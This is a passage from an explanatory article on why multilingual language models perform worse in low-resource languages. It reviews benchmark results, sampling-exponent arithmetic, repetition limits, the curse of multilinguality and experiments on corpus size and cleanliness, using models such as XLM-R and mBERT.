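| --- | --- | --- |
| Telugu | 62.4% | 65.4% |
| Korean | 64.2% | 66.5% |
| Swahili | 68.6% | 76.9% |
| Punjabi | 70.5% | 81.6% |
| Urdu | 74.0% | 64.8% |
| Polish | 79.1% | 65.4% |
| Marathi | 82.2% | 88.1% |

The scores in the first column don't closely follow the amount of text. XLM-R does worse in Korean than in Swahili or Punjabi, although Korean has more text. In the second column, examples for a few dozen words raised XLM-R's Punjabi score from 70.5% to 81.6%. This suggests that the model could already tell the senses apart, but that training on English hadn't taught it to use that ability in Punjabi. That would make Punjabi a case like Q.

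The drops in Urdu and Polish are a reason not to rely on this, though. The Swahili dataset covers 22 words, and under the published splitting procedure only about eight appear in the test set, so one word can move the score by several points. Goworek and colleagues acknowledge that different random splits can give different results.

*AM2iCo* (2021) paired an English sentence with a sentence in one of 14 other languages. All the models did worst on languages that are distant from English and have few resources. This is consistent with the claim that models lose fine distinctions of meaning in such languages. But because every pair includes English, the low scores could also mean that a model keeps those distinctions but aligns the language poorly with English.

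### ALEE: matching a sentence to its translation

The broadest test of fine distinctions is *ALEE*, which covers more than 275 languages. Each test item is a triplet of sentences. One of the published examples uses Sursilvan, a variety of Romansh spoken in the Swiss Alps:

- the original English: "The doctor believes the treatment works"
- the altered English: "The doctor doesn't believe the treatment works"
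- the Sursilvan translation of the original: "Il miedi crei che la terapia funcziuna"

A sentence-embedding model turns the Sursilvan, the original English and the altered English into vectors. The model passes a triplet if the Sursilvan vector has a higher cosine similarity to the original English vector than to the altered one. The score is the share of triplets passed, so random guessing would score about 0.5.

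A program produces the altered sentences, which is how the test can cover so many languages. It converts an English sentence into a graph of who does what to whom, changes one thing in the graph, and writes a new sentence from the result. There are four kinds of change:

- adding a negation, as with the doctor
- swapping the person who acts with the person or thing acted on
- replacing a word with its opposite ("good" becomes "bad")
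- replacing a word with a broader term ("penguin" becomes "bird")

A second model then removes any altered sentence that still means much the same as the original. *ALEE* checked 200 pairs by hand from each of its three collections of translated text and judged at least 99% of them valid. Some of the altered sentences are very odd. One, originally about tidal forces between galaxies, describes a tide that looks at effects and a team that darkens the dark matter, but it still works as a wrong answer.

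Of the 17 models tested, the best averaged 0.88 across the three collections. Negation was the easiest change for most models to detect, and the other three kinds were about equally hard. Changes were harder to detect in longer texts, even though only one sentence in them had changed. In the collection with the most languages, scores were 16% lower for paragraphs than for single sentences.

Across many languages, a language's score correlated strongly with the size of its CC100 corpus, with a Spearman correlation of 0.77 on one collection and 0.73 on another. The altered English sentences are the same whichever language they are paired with, so the differences between languages must come from how the models handle the other language.

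Two other factors track the scores about as well. One is how many pieces the tokenizer cuts a language's sentences into. The more pieces, the lower the score, with correlations of −0.79, −0.71 and −0.52 on the three collections. The other is the data for the second stage of training, in which a sentence-embedding model learns to pull matching pairs of texts together and push others apart. Alibaba publishes the amounts for both stages of one of its encoders, GTE:

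| Collection | Correlation with pretraining text | Correlation with second-stage pairs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FLORES, 200 languages | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| WMT24++, 61 languages | 0.34 | 0.64 |
| BOUQuET, 275 languages | 0.55 | 0.62 |

In the second stage, a model learns which texts belong together, so the stronger link with data from that stage fits an alignment problem better than a pretraining problem. The success of LaBSE, an older Google encoder built to find translated sentence pairs, also fits an alignment problem better. LaBSE came second overall with 0.88, ahead of Qwen3-Embedding 8B at 0.80, although the Qwen model is more than ten times as large. However, languages with a lot of pretraining data usually have a lot of second-stage data too, and GTE is only one model.

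*ALEE* acknowledges that all its edits are in English, so the test measures whether other languages line up with contrasts that English expresses. A model could fail the doctor example because its Sursilvan vector doesn't encode whether the doctor believes anything, or because it encodes this in a direction that English doesn't use. Distinguishing these two causes would require a pair of Sursilvan sentences, one with the negation and one without.

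### Six kinds of Romansh

Romansh has about 60,000 speakers, five traditional written varieties and an official standard, Rumantsch Grischun, for government documents and communication between speakers of different varieties. *ALEE* reports scores for all six. Most models score 10% to 20% lower on Romansh than their average across languages.

| Variety | Speakers | Score of the best model | Median pieces per text |
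| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rumantsch Grischun | government documents only | 0.81 | 58 |
| Vallader | 6,500 | 0.80 | 61 |
| Sursilvan | 18,000 | 0.81 | 59 |
| Puter | 5,500 | 0.80 | 58 |
| Surmiran | 3,000 | 0.78 | 64 |
| Sutsilvan | 1,000 | 0.78 | 65 |

The best model here, the instruction-tuned version of Microsoft's multilingual E5, scores only slightly lower on the smallest varieties than on the largest, and other models show a similar decline. The standard variety, which nobody grew up speaking, gets the highest scores, presumably because Swiss authorities publish in it.

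*ALEE* reports a correlation of −0.986 between the number of pieces and the average score across the six Romansh varieties. The rounded medians and scores it prints give only about −0.7, because Puter has as few pieces as the standard but scores lower. With only six points, the exact figure doesn't mean much. The differences between varieties are small compared with the gap between Romansh and the big languages.

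### Pairs inside one language

Tests that compare sentences within a single language avoid the alignment problem. The largest, Jumelet, Weissweiler and colleagues' *MultiBLiMP 1.0* (2025), has 128,321 pairs of sentences in 101 languages. In each pair, one sentence is grammatical and the other breaks an agreement rule, as in "The boys walk" and "The boys walks". A model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability.

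A program built the pairs from existing grammatical databases. It first had to check that the "wrong" version is actually wrong in each language. In Turkish, for example, a plural subject can take a singular verb, so a pair that treated the singular verb as an error would penalise models for accepting correct Turkish.

Jumelet and colleagues grouped languages by how common they are in Common Crawl. They tested large multilingual decoders and Goldfish, a set of small models each trained on at most a gigabyte of text in one language.

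| Model | Rarest 60% of languages | Middle 30% | Most common 10% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 70B | 81.1% | 93.9% | 97.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 78.3% | 96.3% | 98.0% |
| Goldfish (70 languages only) | 88.0% | 95.6% | 95.9% |

Here the big models do lose distinctions in rarer languages, and misalignment with English can't explain it. But the Goldfish results show that the text for many of these languages was enough to learn the rule from. The Goldfish models averaged 93.8% on the 70 languages they cover, against 92.6% for Llama 3 70B, which has 560 times as many parameters. They were significantly better than every other model in 14 languages. Jumelet and colleagues think a model can learn a language less well when that language makes up only a tiny part of the training mix, and that differences in data quality could also be involved.

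Agreement is a matter of grammar, though, so a model could master it and still confuse the senses of a word. It is also fairly easy for models. *Copy First, Translate Later* (2026) reports that the Goldfish models average 95.8% on the test across European languages. All the models tested are decoders, so scoring XLM-R, an encoder, would require a different procedure.

The nearest equivalent for meaning is *XCOMPS* (He, Nie and colleagues, 2025), which uses concept pairs in 17 languages to test whether a model attributes the right properties to a concept. Decoders did worse in low-resource languages, even though the concepts were the same. In general, they also did much worse when the wrong answer was close in meaning to the right one. Languages with more complex word forms had weaker results too, so scarce data is again not the only possible cause. Testing subtle contrasts within one language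 is about as close as anyone has come to testing nuance in the literal sense.

### Whether realigning helps

If misalignment were the main problem, aligning a model's languages better should raise its scores. Wu (2022), in *How Do Multilingual Encoders Learn Cross-Lingual Representation?*, tried this by training encoders on translated sentence pairs. Given "He ate an apple" and its Spanish translation, for example, the training pulls the vectors for "ate" and "comió" together and pushes the vectors for other words away. Wu then trained the encoders on English examples of several tasks and tested them in nine other languages. The extra alignment helped mBERT in some cases but did not improve XLM-R.

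So XLM-R's languages may already be aligned about as well as this method can align them, at least for ordinary tasks. That makes misalignment a less plausible explanation for its weak results elsewhere. But an average over nine languages can hide a gain in one, and Wu's tasks didn't include distinguishing word senses.

Evidence from decoders' internal vectors suggests the opposite. *Probing* means training a simple classifier on these vectors to detect some property of the text. The classifier's weights form a vector that shows the direction in which the model stores that property. *Exploring Multilingual Probing in Large Language Models* (2024) compared these directions across 16 languages. The directions for English, German, French, Chinese, Spanish and Russian were strongly correlated, but those for low-resource languages correlated weakly with those for high-resource languages and with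 each other.

This pattern looks like misalignment, in which the model stores the same property in a different direction in each small language, as in Q, but a blurred representation would also produce it. If a model barely records a property in some language, the classifier has little information to use, and the direction it finds will be partly random. Random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost uncorrelated with any other direction. A classifier that is accurate but points in an unusual direction would be good evidence for misalignment, while an inaccurate one leaves the question open.

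## Experiments that change the amount of text

Researchers study the effect of a small corpus by training new models on different amounts of text. The effect depends partly on how developers mix the languages during training.

### How often a model sees each language

Developers rarely give each language a share of training in proportion to its text. For XLM-R, Conneau and colleagues used this formula:

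share of language i = nᵢ^α / Σⱼ nⱼ^α

Here nᵢ is the size of the language's corpus, and α is an exponent between 0 and 1. Each language's share matches its share of the text when α = 1, and all languages get equal shares when α = 0. Conneau and colleagues chose 0.3.

Sundanese, with 10 million tokens in CC100, gets much the same treatment as Oromo. The corpus has about 5,561 times as much English. Since 5,561^0.3 is about 13.3, XLM-R drew on English only about 13 times as often, so each Sundanese token came up about 5,561 / 13.3 ≈ 418 times as often as each English one. (Token counts again stand in for sentence counts.) Other exponents would give these ratios:

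| Exponent α | Training text, English to Sundanese | Repeats of each token, Sundanese to English |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5,561 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| 0.7 | 418 to 1 | 13 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 75 to 1 | 75 to 1 |
| 0.3 | 13 to 1 | 418 to 1 |
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 5,561 to 1 |

The token counts for all the languages in CC100 can also be used to estimate roughly how many times XLM-R went through each corpus. With an exponent of 0.3, Sundanese gets about 0.27% of the training text. XLM-R processed about 6 trillion tokens, according to Marone and colleagues, so about 16 billion of them were Sundanese. The model therefore went through its Sundanese corpus about 1,600 times and its English corpus about four times.

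No single exponent suits every language. Conneau and colleagues varied the exponent in a 100-language model trained on Wikipedia. Higher values improved results in English and French but worsened them in Swahili and Urdu. An exponent of 0.3 gave the best overall average.

### What repetition is worth

Training on the same text again can still help, because the program blanks out different tokens on each pass. But the gains shrink, and eventually the network starts to memorise its training sentences instead of learning patterns that carry over to new ones. This is called overfitting. Its usual sign is that the network's guesses keep improving on the training text but stop improving on text kept out of training.

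Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, put the shrinking returns into a formula. They trained models of up to 8 billion parameters in 774 separate runs. If a language has U tokens of distinct text and the model processes D tokens of it, the amount of fresh text this is worth is

- D, as long as D is no more than U
- U × [1 + (1 − e^(−λ(D/U − 1))) / λ], once the model starts repeating text

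The number λ sets how fast repetition loses its value. If λ is 0.5, a second pass over a corpus is worth about 79% as much as the same amount of new text, and even endless repetition never makes the corpus count for more than three times its real size. In that case, 1,600 passes over 10 million Sundanese tokens would be worth at most 30 million new tokens. The true λ may be different, but any positive value puts a limit on what repetition can add. In the *ATLAS* runs, returns visibly diminished in Hindi and Swahili, where the models had to repeat their text many times.

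A low sampling exponent can give a small language more training steps, but it takes those steps from other languages and can't replace missing text.

### The subword vocabulary

Languages in a multilingual model also share a vocabulary, a fixed list of subword tokens. mBERT has about 115,000 tokens and XLM-R has 250,000. A program builds the list from word pieces that are frequent in a sample of text, so languages with more text in the sample get more whole words. The tokenizer splits words in the other languages into smaller fragments.

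Wu and Dredze counted how many of mBERT's tokens appear at all in four smaller Wikipedias:

- Afrikaans: 51%
- Latvian: 49%
- Mongolian: 37%
- Yoruba: 26%

These figures are better than one might expect, but many of the tokens are rare in those languages. A vocabulary built for a single language contains far more tokens that are common in that language.

Conneau and colleagues increased the vocabulary of a 100-language model from 32,000 to 256,000 tokens and narrowed the rest of the network to keep the total number of parameters constant. Average XNLI accuracy rose by 2.8%. But a large vocabulary uses many parameters. The smaller XLM-R stores 768 numbers for each of its 250,000 tokens, or 192 million of its 270 million parameters.

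The amount of text in a given number of tokens also depends on how the tokenizer splits the language. *One Form to Transfer Them All* (2026) reports that Hindi, Urdu, Tamil and Malayalam documents in *FineWeb2* take 2.5 to 3.5 times as many tokens in their own scripts as in Latin letters. A model trained on a fixed number of tokens per step therefore processes far fewer documents in these languages, and their corpora contain less text than their token counts suggest.

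### Small languages on their own

Wu and Dredze tested whether mBERT does poorly in small languages because those languages share a network with a hundred others. They trained new BERT models on the Wikipedia text of one language at a time, for Latvian, Afrikaans, Mongolian and Yoruba. If sharing were the problem, a Mongolian-only model should beat mBERT in Mongolian.

The experiments used four settings for each language. The default had 12 layers, like mBERT, with a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens and passages of 256 tokens. The other three used 6 layers, a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens, or passages of 128 tokens (which allowed more passages per training step). The table shows F1 on name recognition.

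| Language | Tokens in Wikipedia | mBERT | Own model, default | Own model, best setting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Afrikaans | 28.8 million | 93.4 | 90.9 | 91.8 |
| Latvian | 21.8 million | 93.9 | 93.0 | 93.4 |
| Mongolian | 6.4 million | 64.7 | 56.2 | 58.9 |
| Yoruba | 0.9 million | 80.5 | 72.6 | 80.2 |

mBERT won in every language. It also won on parsing in Latvian and Afrikaans, the two languages with data for that task. The only victory for a single-language model was in Latvian part-of-speech tagging, by 95.8% to 95.7%.

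The scores for the two smallest languages depend heavily on the settings. The smaller vocabulary raised the Yoruba score from 72.6 to 80.2 but cut the Mongolian score from 56.2 to 41.7, so a gap of a few points between two models could be due to the settings alone. Still, the Mongolian model scored more than five points below mBERT under all four settings.

A fairer objection is that Wu and Dredze trained each model for only about 20 hours on one graphics processor. This probably held back the Latvian and Afrikaans models, whose predictions on held-out text were still improving when training ended. The Mongolian and Yoruba models' predictions had stopped improving and the models had begun to overfit, so more computing time would not have helped them much without more text.

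Wu and Dredze also trained two models on pairs of related languages, with the default settings.

| Model | Names (F1) | Parsing (words attached and labelled correctly) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Afrikaans alone | 90.9 | 80.1% |
| Afrikaans and Dutch | 91.9 | 81.7% |
| mBERT, in Afrikaans | 93.4 | 83.2% |
| Latvian alone | 93.0 | 74.2% |
| Latvian and Lithuanian | 93.2 | 74.4% |
| mBERT, in Latvian | 93.9 | 77.8% |

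Dutch helped Afrikaans more than Lithuanian helped Latvian. Dutch has over ten times as much Wikipedia text as Afrikaans, whereas the Lithuanian and Latvian Wikipedias are about the same size. Afrikaans also descends from Dutch, so the larger benefit could come from the amount of Dutch text, the closeness of the two languages, or both. Mongolian and Yoruba had no close relative in mBERT to pair them with.

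These results make it unlikely that sharing is the main cause of mBERT's weakness in small languages. Sharing may do some harm, but in these four languages the benefit of text from the other languages outweighed it.

### Wikipedia against Common Crawl

If too little text is the problem, adding text in the same language should help. When Conneau and colleagues replaced Wikipedia with Common Crawl as the training text for their seven-language model, its Swahili score rose by ten points, but the new text differed in kind as well as amount.

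They also trained single-language BERT models on each source, capping the Common Crawl text at 60 gigabytes per language. These results help to separate the two effects. The table shows XNLI accuracy.

| Language | Wikipedia | Common Crawl | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 84.5% | 86.7% | 2.2 |
| French | 78.6% | 81.2% | 2.6 |
| German | 80.0% | 81.2% | 1.2 |
| Russian | 75.5% | 78.2% | 2.7 |
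| Chinese | 77.7% | 79.5% | 1.8 |
| Swahili | 60.1% | 70.8% | 10.7 |
| Urdu | 57.3% | 65.1% | 7.8 |

The text for all seven languages changed from encyclopedia articles to web pages. The five with large Wikipedias gained one to three points, and Swahili and Urdu gained eight to eleven. If web pages were just better preparation for this test, the gains should have been more even. I would roughly attribute two points to the change in the kind of text and the rest to the amount, though the split could differ by language. Swahili's Wikipedia may also be worse than its web text, in which case some of its gain comes from quality.

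The Wikipedia models for Swahili and Urdu did about as well as a network with random starting weights, so they had learned almost nothing useful for the test from pretraining on that little text. Conneau and colleagues concluded that, for these two languages, models trained on Wikipedia rely heavily on transfer from other languages.

Common Crawl can add a lot of text even for languages considered small. Wu and Dredze note that Mongolian has 6 million tokens in Wikipedia and 248 million in the Common Crawl corpus used to train XLM-R. By mBERT's standards, the larger figure would make Mongolian a high-resource language.

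### The curse of multilinguality

Adding languages to a model improves its results at first and then worsens them. When Conneau and colleagues went from 7 languages to 15, results improved, especially in Swahili and Urdu. Beyond 15, accuracy fell in all languages, a decline they called the curse of multilinguality. This decline accounts for the drop from 71.8% to 67.7% on the way to 100 languages.

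Their explanation is that languages compete for the network's capacity, its fixed number of parameters. Languages can share some parameters, since a pattern learned from Dutch may also help with Afrikaans, but they also need some of their own.

Conneau and colleagues checked this by making the network wider as they added languages, from 768 numbers per token with 7 languages to 960 with 30 and 1,152 with 100. The 30-language model then did as well as the 7-language one, but the 100-language model still did worse. They blamed its vocabulary, which they had kept at 150,000 tokens for all three models.

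Vocabulary can't be the only cause, however. *Scaling Multilingual Pretraining of Pixel Language Models* (2026) tested models that read text as images and so have no subword vocabulary. The amounts of text and computing per language stayed constant as the number of languages grew, but scores in the four original languages still fell on all five tests. A larger model recovered the losses and beat the four-language model on every test. Adding languages that used the same script lowered scores about as much as adding languages with new scripts.

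The decline can come much sooner on a narrow task. *The Curse of Multilinguality in Lexical Normalization* (2026) studied models that turn informal spellings into standard ones. On average, a language did best in a model trained on two or three languages. At 12 languages, performance was down about 40%, even though each added language increased the total amount of training text. When the total was capped, performance was down about 52%. Capping the total leaves less text for each language, so the 52% drop combines the effects of less text and more languages, but the 40% drop is hard to attribute to a shortage of text.

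*There is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality For Embedding Space Structure* (2026) proves that the representation space has to grow only with the logarithm of the number of languages to keep them all well organised. Going from 100 languages to 1,000 would then take no more extra space than going from 10 to 100, which suggests that the size of the vectors isn't the limit. The paper still found a decline in real models, which varied in size with the training data, computing power and test conditions. Training may therefore fail to find a good arrangement of a thousand languages even if one exists.

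### Ten thousand small models

In the largest controlled experiment on the amount of text, Chang, Arnett and colleagues trained more than 10,000 models covering 252 languages (*When Is Multilinguality a Curse?*, 2023).

The researchers first trained 1,989 single-language models. For each language, they used 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion tokens, as far as the text allowed. All 252 languages had enough text for the smallest amount, and 28 had enough for all four. They kept each language's tokenizer fixed, so that only the amount of text changed between models of the same language.

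Models trained on more text predicted new text better, though the gains shrank as the corpus grew. This is the clearest evidence that a shortage of text by itself makes a model worse, because each language is compared only with itself. At 1 million tokens, model size made little difference, which fits Wu and Dredze's finding that their Yoruba model lacked text, not computing time.

They then trained 8,454 multilingual models, each on text in one target language and ten others. They chose either the ten most similar languages or the ten least similar, based on grammar, geography and shared vocabulary. For each model, they used the single-language curves to estimate how much text in the target language alone would have given the same score.

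A language with 1 million tokens of text benefited most from an extra 100 million tokens in similar languages, which helped as much as 33% more text in the target language. The same amount of text in dissimilar languages helped as much as 22% more. It therefore took around 300 tokens in similar languages to match the benefit of each of the 330,000 extra tokens in the target language. Raising the extra text to 1 billion tokens reduced the benefit, and 10 million tokens had almost no effect.

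Similarity in grammar mattered most. It explained 24.2% of the variation in the results, and adding geography and shared vocabulary raised that only to 26.4%.

Adding other languages did harm when the target language already had plenty of text. When the target language had 1 billion tokens, adding 1 billion tokens of other languages was like deleting 63% of its corpus. Similar languages did slightly more harm than dissimilar ones, the reverse of the pattern in small languages.

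The main limitation is that the largest of these models has about 45 million parameters, while the smaller XLM-R has six times as many. Model size clearly affected the results:

| Model | Gain for a language with 1 million tokens | Loss for a language with 1 billion tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Smallest (about 9 million parameters) | like 12% more text | like 88% less text |
| Largest (about 45 million parameters) | like 33% more text | like 63% less text |

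Both columns improve with model size, so an encoder as big as XLM-R probably gains more than 33% in its smallest languages and loses less than 63% in its largest. Chang and colleagues argue that a model big enough for dozens of large languages would be impractical, and that their results can reasonably be extrapolated. The extrapolation is more convincing for the effect of corpus size within one language than for exactly how much languages lose by sharing a model.

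These models also differ from XLM-R in that they are decoders, each had ten extra languages instead of 99, and the researchers didn't oversample the small ones. They measured how well the models predict text, so the results don't directly show whether a model distinguishes the senses of a word.

### Larger models

Recent studies have used models up to 180 times as large, and they find a milder curse. Longpre and colleagues fitted the following formula to the average penalty, or loss, in a language when a model of N parameters learns K languages from D tokens of each:

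loss = L∞ + A × K^0.11 / N^a + B × K^(−0.04) / D^b

L∞ is the loss that would remain however large the model or its training text, and A, B, a and b are constants that come from the data. The middle term is the loss from limited model capacity, which grows with the number of languages because the exponent 0.11 is positive. The last term is the loss from limited text, which shrinks slightly as languages are added because training on one language helps the model learn others.

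Increasing the number of languages from 7 to 100 with the same model size and the same text per language would raise the capacity term by 34% and lower the text term by 10%. To avoid any loss when the number of languages quadruples, a developer would need a model 1.4 times as large and 2.74 times as much text in total, which is about 32% less text per language.

That last figure is less encouraging for small languages than it sounds, because the formula assumes equal training for every language and doesn't account for repetition. A language with 10 million tokens would start repeating its text almost immediately.

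Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*, found almost no curse of multilinguality. They trained decoders with 3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, keeping English at 40% and dividing the rest among 25 to 400 languages. The table shows the loss in English.

| Languages | Text in natural proportions | Small languages oversampled |
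| --- | --- | --- |
| 25 | 2.678 | 2.675 |
| 100 | 2.682 | 2.687 |
| 400 | 2.678 | 2.707 |

Adding 375 languages in their natural proportions did not affect performance in English. With the oversampled mixture, which used a setting roughly equivalent to XLM-R's exponent of 0.3, performance in English got slightly worse and the average loss in the other languages rose by up to 0.1. A rise of 0.1 corresponds to about 10% higher perplexity.

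Foroutan and colleagues attribute the rise in loss to noisy text in the smallest languages, which the model sees more often under oversampling. *UberWeb* (2026) likewise argues that apparent capacity limits often come from low-quality data. But Foroutan and colleagues didn't clean the text and retrain, so their explanation remains a guess. Oversampling also takes text away from the bigger languages and repeats the small corpora more, and either change could raise the loss.

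The stable result for natural proportions may not mean that the model works well for speakers of small languages, because the losses for the other languages are weighted averages. If the weights follow the amount of text, a language ranked 390th hardly affects the average, however badly the model handles it. Such a language also gets almost no training in natural proportions.

A separate experiment in the same study supports the view that the absolute amount of text matters more than a language's share. Foroutan and colleagues trained smaller models on 30 languages and varied the proportion of English. When the total was fixed at 100 billion tokens, loss in the other languages was stable until English passed about 40%, then rose. When they kept 90 billion tokens of other languages and added English on top, even 60% English did no harm. The rise in loss therefore came from cutting the other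 languages' text rather than from the high share of English.

### Which languages help

If a small language depends on transfer, the choice of companions matters. Researchers disagree about what makes a good one.

Foroutan and colleagues trained models on Slavic languages and on languages in the Cyrillic script, with English, Russian or both as the main source of extra text. English and Russian worked equally well as long as they made up no more than half of the training text. When the main language made up 60% or more, leaving little text in the other languages, Russian was slightly better. Using both gave the lowest loss.

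Longpre and colleagues trained models on pairs of languages and measured how much text each pair needed to match a single-language model. English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of 30 languages. Sharing a script helped more than belonging to the same family, and often only one language in a pair benefited. They measured 80 pairs directly and estimated the rest. The measurements were taken at 42 billion tokens, so they are weak evidence about languages with only a few million.

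The evidence closest to XLM-R comes from *Interference Matrix*, in which Alastruey, Janeiro and colleagues (2025) trained small BERT-like encoders on every pair of 83 languages. They also found that interference is asymmetric and follows script, while language family didn't predict it. This doesn't fit well with Chang and colleagues' results for small decoders, where grammar mattered more than shared vocabulary. The tokenizer may explain the difference, because Chang and colleagues gave each target language its own, which removes much of the advantage of a common script.

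Developers who care about one language usually do better to start from an existing multilingual model. In Longpre and colleagues' experiments, further training of a multilingual model gave better results than training from scratch until training reached 144 to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language, and few languages have that much text.

### Adding the rarest languages last

Marone and colleagues wanted to avoid going through any small corpus more than about five times when training their 1,800-language encoder, so they added languages in stages and lowered the sampling exponent as they went.

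| Stage | Tokens processed | Languages | Exponent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main pretraining | 2.3 trillion | 60 | 0.7 |
| Middle | 600 billion | 110 | 0.5 |
| Final | 100 billion | 1,833 | 0.3 |

The 1,723 rarest languages appear only in about the last 3% of training. By then the model has learned many of their relatives, such as Icelandic for Faroese, so it should need less text to learn the rare languages.

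To test the final stage, they ran several versions of it from the same starting point, including one with the 110 languages of the middle stage and one with all 1,833. Adding the rare languages raised F1 on the question-answering tests by 12.1 points in Tigrinya, which is spoken in Eritrea and Ethiopia, and by 15.4 points in Faroese.

These gains were 68% and 26% of the earlier scores, so the model without the rare languages scored about 18 in Tigrinya and 59 in Faroese. It could already answer many Faroese questions with no Faroese corpus in its training mix. A short final training stage added almost as many points in Tigrinya as in Faroese, although the model started from a much lower score in Tigrinya.

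This is good evidence that even a little text in a language helps a model that already covers many others. Besides Tigrinya and Faroese, the larger mixture contains about 1,700 other languages and has less English, but those changes alone seem unlikely to produce gains this large.

The test compares adding a language late with never adding it, rather than with including it from the start, as other encoders do. Foroutan and colleagues came closer to that second comparison with their 3-billion-parameter decoders. They trained one on all languages throughout, and others on English or a few large languages before the rest. Each time they added languages, the loss in the earlier ones rose for a while and then recovered. By the end, the average loss outside English and the other large languages was about the same whatever the order.

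In those runs, however, the languages added late had at least half of the training left to catch up, compared with about 3% in Marone and colleagues' schedule. A late start may therefore give small languages no better results than an early one, but it avoids repeating the same few million tokens hundreds of times.

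## Experiments that change how clean the text is

Cleaning a corpus nearly always makes it smaller, so experiments on cleanliness tend to change the amount of text too. Two studies of encoders compared existing corpora and found that human ratings of the text hardly predicted how well the models performed. Studies of generative models, mostly in languages with billions of words to spare, found clear gains from filtering.

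### How noise could affect training

The audits kept finding wrong-language text, boilerplate, repeated text and broken fragments. Judging by how fill-in-the-blank training works, each should affect a model differently.

Wrong-language text does little direct damage in a multilingual model. XLM-R gets no label for the language of a passage, so Russian text in the Kyrgyz corpus works as more Russian text. But it takes up training time meant for Kyrgyz. Suppose a share p of a small corpus is usable and developers sample each language in proportion to its corpus size raised to the power 0.3, as for XLM-R. Removing the unusable text multiplies the corpus size by p and the language's share of training by p^0.3. The usable sentences then fill that whole share instead of a fraction p of the old one, so each one appears in training p^0.3 / p = p^(−0.7) times as often. That is 1.6 times as often if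 half the corpus was usable, and 5 times if a tenth was.

In the smallest languages, cleaning the corpus mainly makes the model repeat the same sentences more often, which helps little if it was already repeating them. XLM-R went through its Sundanese corpus roughly 1,600 times, so increasing that to a few thousand would add almost nothing.

Boilerplate also wastes training steps. Once a model has learned a phrase such as "all rights reserved", it predicts the missing words with near certainty. When it gives the right word a probability of 0.99, the penalty is about 0.01 and the weights hardly change. Repeated text has the same effect once the model has memorised it, and it also leads to overfitting sooner because each duplicate acts as an extra pass over the same text.

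Broken fragments, such as strings of product codes, could do the most harm per token because nothing in them helps a model predict the missing piece. A model that gives equal probability to each of XLM-R's 250,000 tokens gets a penalty of about 12.4. Large penalties tend to cause large adjustments to the model, and here those adjustments aren't useful. The experiments below compare whole corpora with mixed noise, so they don't show which kind of noise matters most.

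### A hand-picked Basque corpus

In *Does Corpus Quality Really Matter for Low-Resource Languages?*, Artetxe, Aldabe and colleagues (2022) built a clean Basque corpus, EusCrawl, instead of filtering a dirty one. They chose 33 websites with good Basque writing, mostly local and national news, and wrote a program to extract the text of each. EusCrawl is almost exactly as big as the Basque part of CC100. Much of its text is missing from CC100 and mC4, because their filters throw away good pages and Common Crawl covers only part of the web.

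Native speakers then judged 100 documents from each corpus without knowing which corpus each came from. They rated 66% of the EusCrawl documents high quality, compared with less than a third of those from CC100 and less than a third from mC4. mC4 in particular had many documents in the wrong language or in poor Basque.

To see whether this mattered, Artetxe and colleagues trained one Basque encoder on each corpus and another on Basque Wikipedia. They used the design of RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT. They fine-tuned the encoders on five tasks: sorting texts by topic, judging sentiment, detecting the writer's stance on vaccines, finding names and answering questions.

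| Corpus | Tokens | Rated high quality | Average F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EusCrawl | 423 million | 66% | 66.5 |
| CC100 | 416 million | under 33% | 67.9 |
| mC4 | 1,004 million | under 33% | 67.2 |
| Wikipedia | 66 million | not rated | 58.9 |

EusCrawl, the cleanest corpus, scored slightly below CC100 and mC4. Most of that gap comes from stance detection, where scores varied by several points between runs of the same model. Without that task, the averages are 68.8 for EusCrawl, 69.0 for CC100 and 69.2 for mC4. The stance and sentiment tests also use tweets, which are closer to general web text than to news, so EusCrawl was at a disadvantage there. A larger RoBERTa trained on EusCrawl averaged 69.0, so enlarging the network made more difference than choosing among the three corpora.

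If documents are of similar length across quality levels, EusCrawl contains about 280 million tokens of high-quality text and CC100 contains fewer than 140 million. Having less than half as much high-quality text had no visible effect on the results. Either the mediocre text in CC100 was also useful for training, or these tasks aren't sensitive enough to show the difference.

Artetxe and colleagues attribute the Wikipedia model's poor result to Wikipedia's small size and narrow subject matter. With 125,000 training steps of 2,048 passages each, the Wikipedia model went through its text about 2,000 times, and the CC100 model about 315 times. Text quality may also have contributed. Most of the bad content in EusCrawl was in its Wikipedia articles, such as a two-sentence stub about a genus of lizards, and the Wikipedia model trained only on Wikipedia.

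The study covers one language, and its corpora differ in subject as well as cleanliness, as Artetxe and colleagues acknowledge. Their tasks test understanding, and they suspect that corpus quality matters more for generating text.

### Four corpora in five languages

Van Noord, Kuzman and colleagues (2024) ran a similar comparison on more languages in *Do Language Models Care About Text Quality?* They compared CC100, mC4, OSCAR and MaCoCu. A European project built MaCoCu by crawling national web domains, such as Albania's .al, without using Common Crawl.

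Van Noord and colleagues hired two professional linguists for each of 11 European languages and had them label 200 paragraphs per corpus. The labels ran from "wrong language or not language" to "publishable text". The linguists often disagreed about whether a paragraph was publishable or merely readable, but both labels count as running text here. For OSCAR, the researchers used only paragraphs that the language identifier had assigned to the right language, which probably raised OSCAR's rating.

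They then continued training the smaller XLM-R on each corpus for 50,000 steps, in Albanian, Icelandic, Slovenian, and Croatian and Serbian together. They fine-tuned each resulting model on four tasks and ranked the models on each task. Position 1 is the best, and models share a position unless the difference between them is statistically significant. The ratings in the table are averages over the seven languages that all four corpora cover.

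| Training text | Running text | Compressed size | Average position |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MaCoCu | 84.2% | 19.8 GB | 2.40 |
| OSCAR | 84.1% | 3.3 GB | 3.05 |
| CC100 | 79.4% | 18.4 GB | 1.25 |
| mC4 | 63.7% | 23.4 GB | 2.80 |
| All four combined | | | 1.95 |
| No further training | | | 4.35 |

(The position printed for mC4 in Icelandic doesn't match its results on the individual tasks. Correcting it would give mC4 an average of 2.60, with the order unchanged.)

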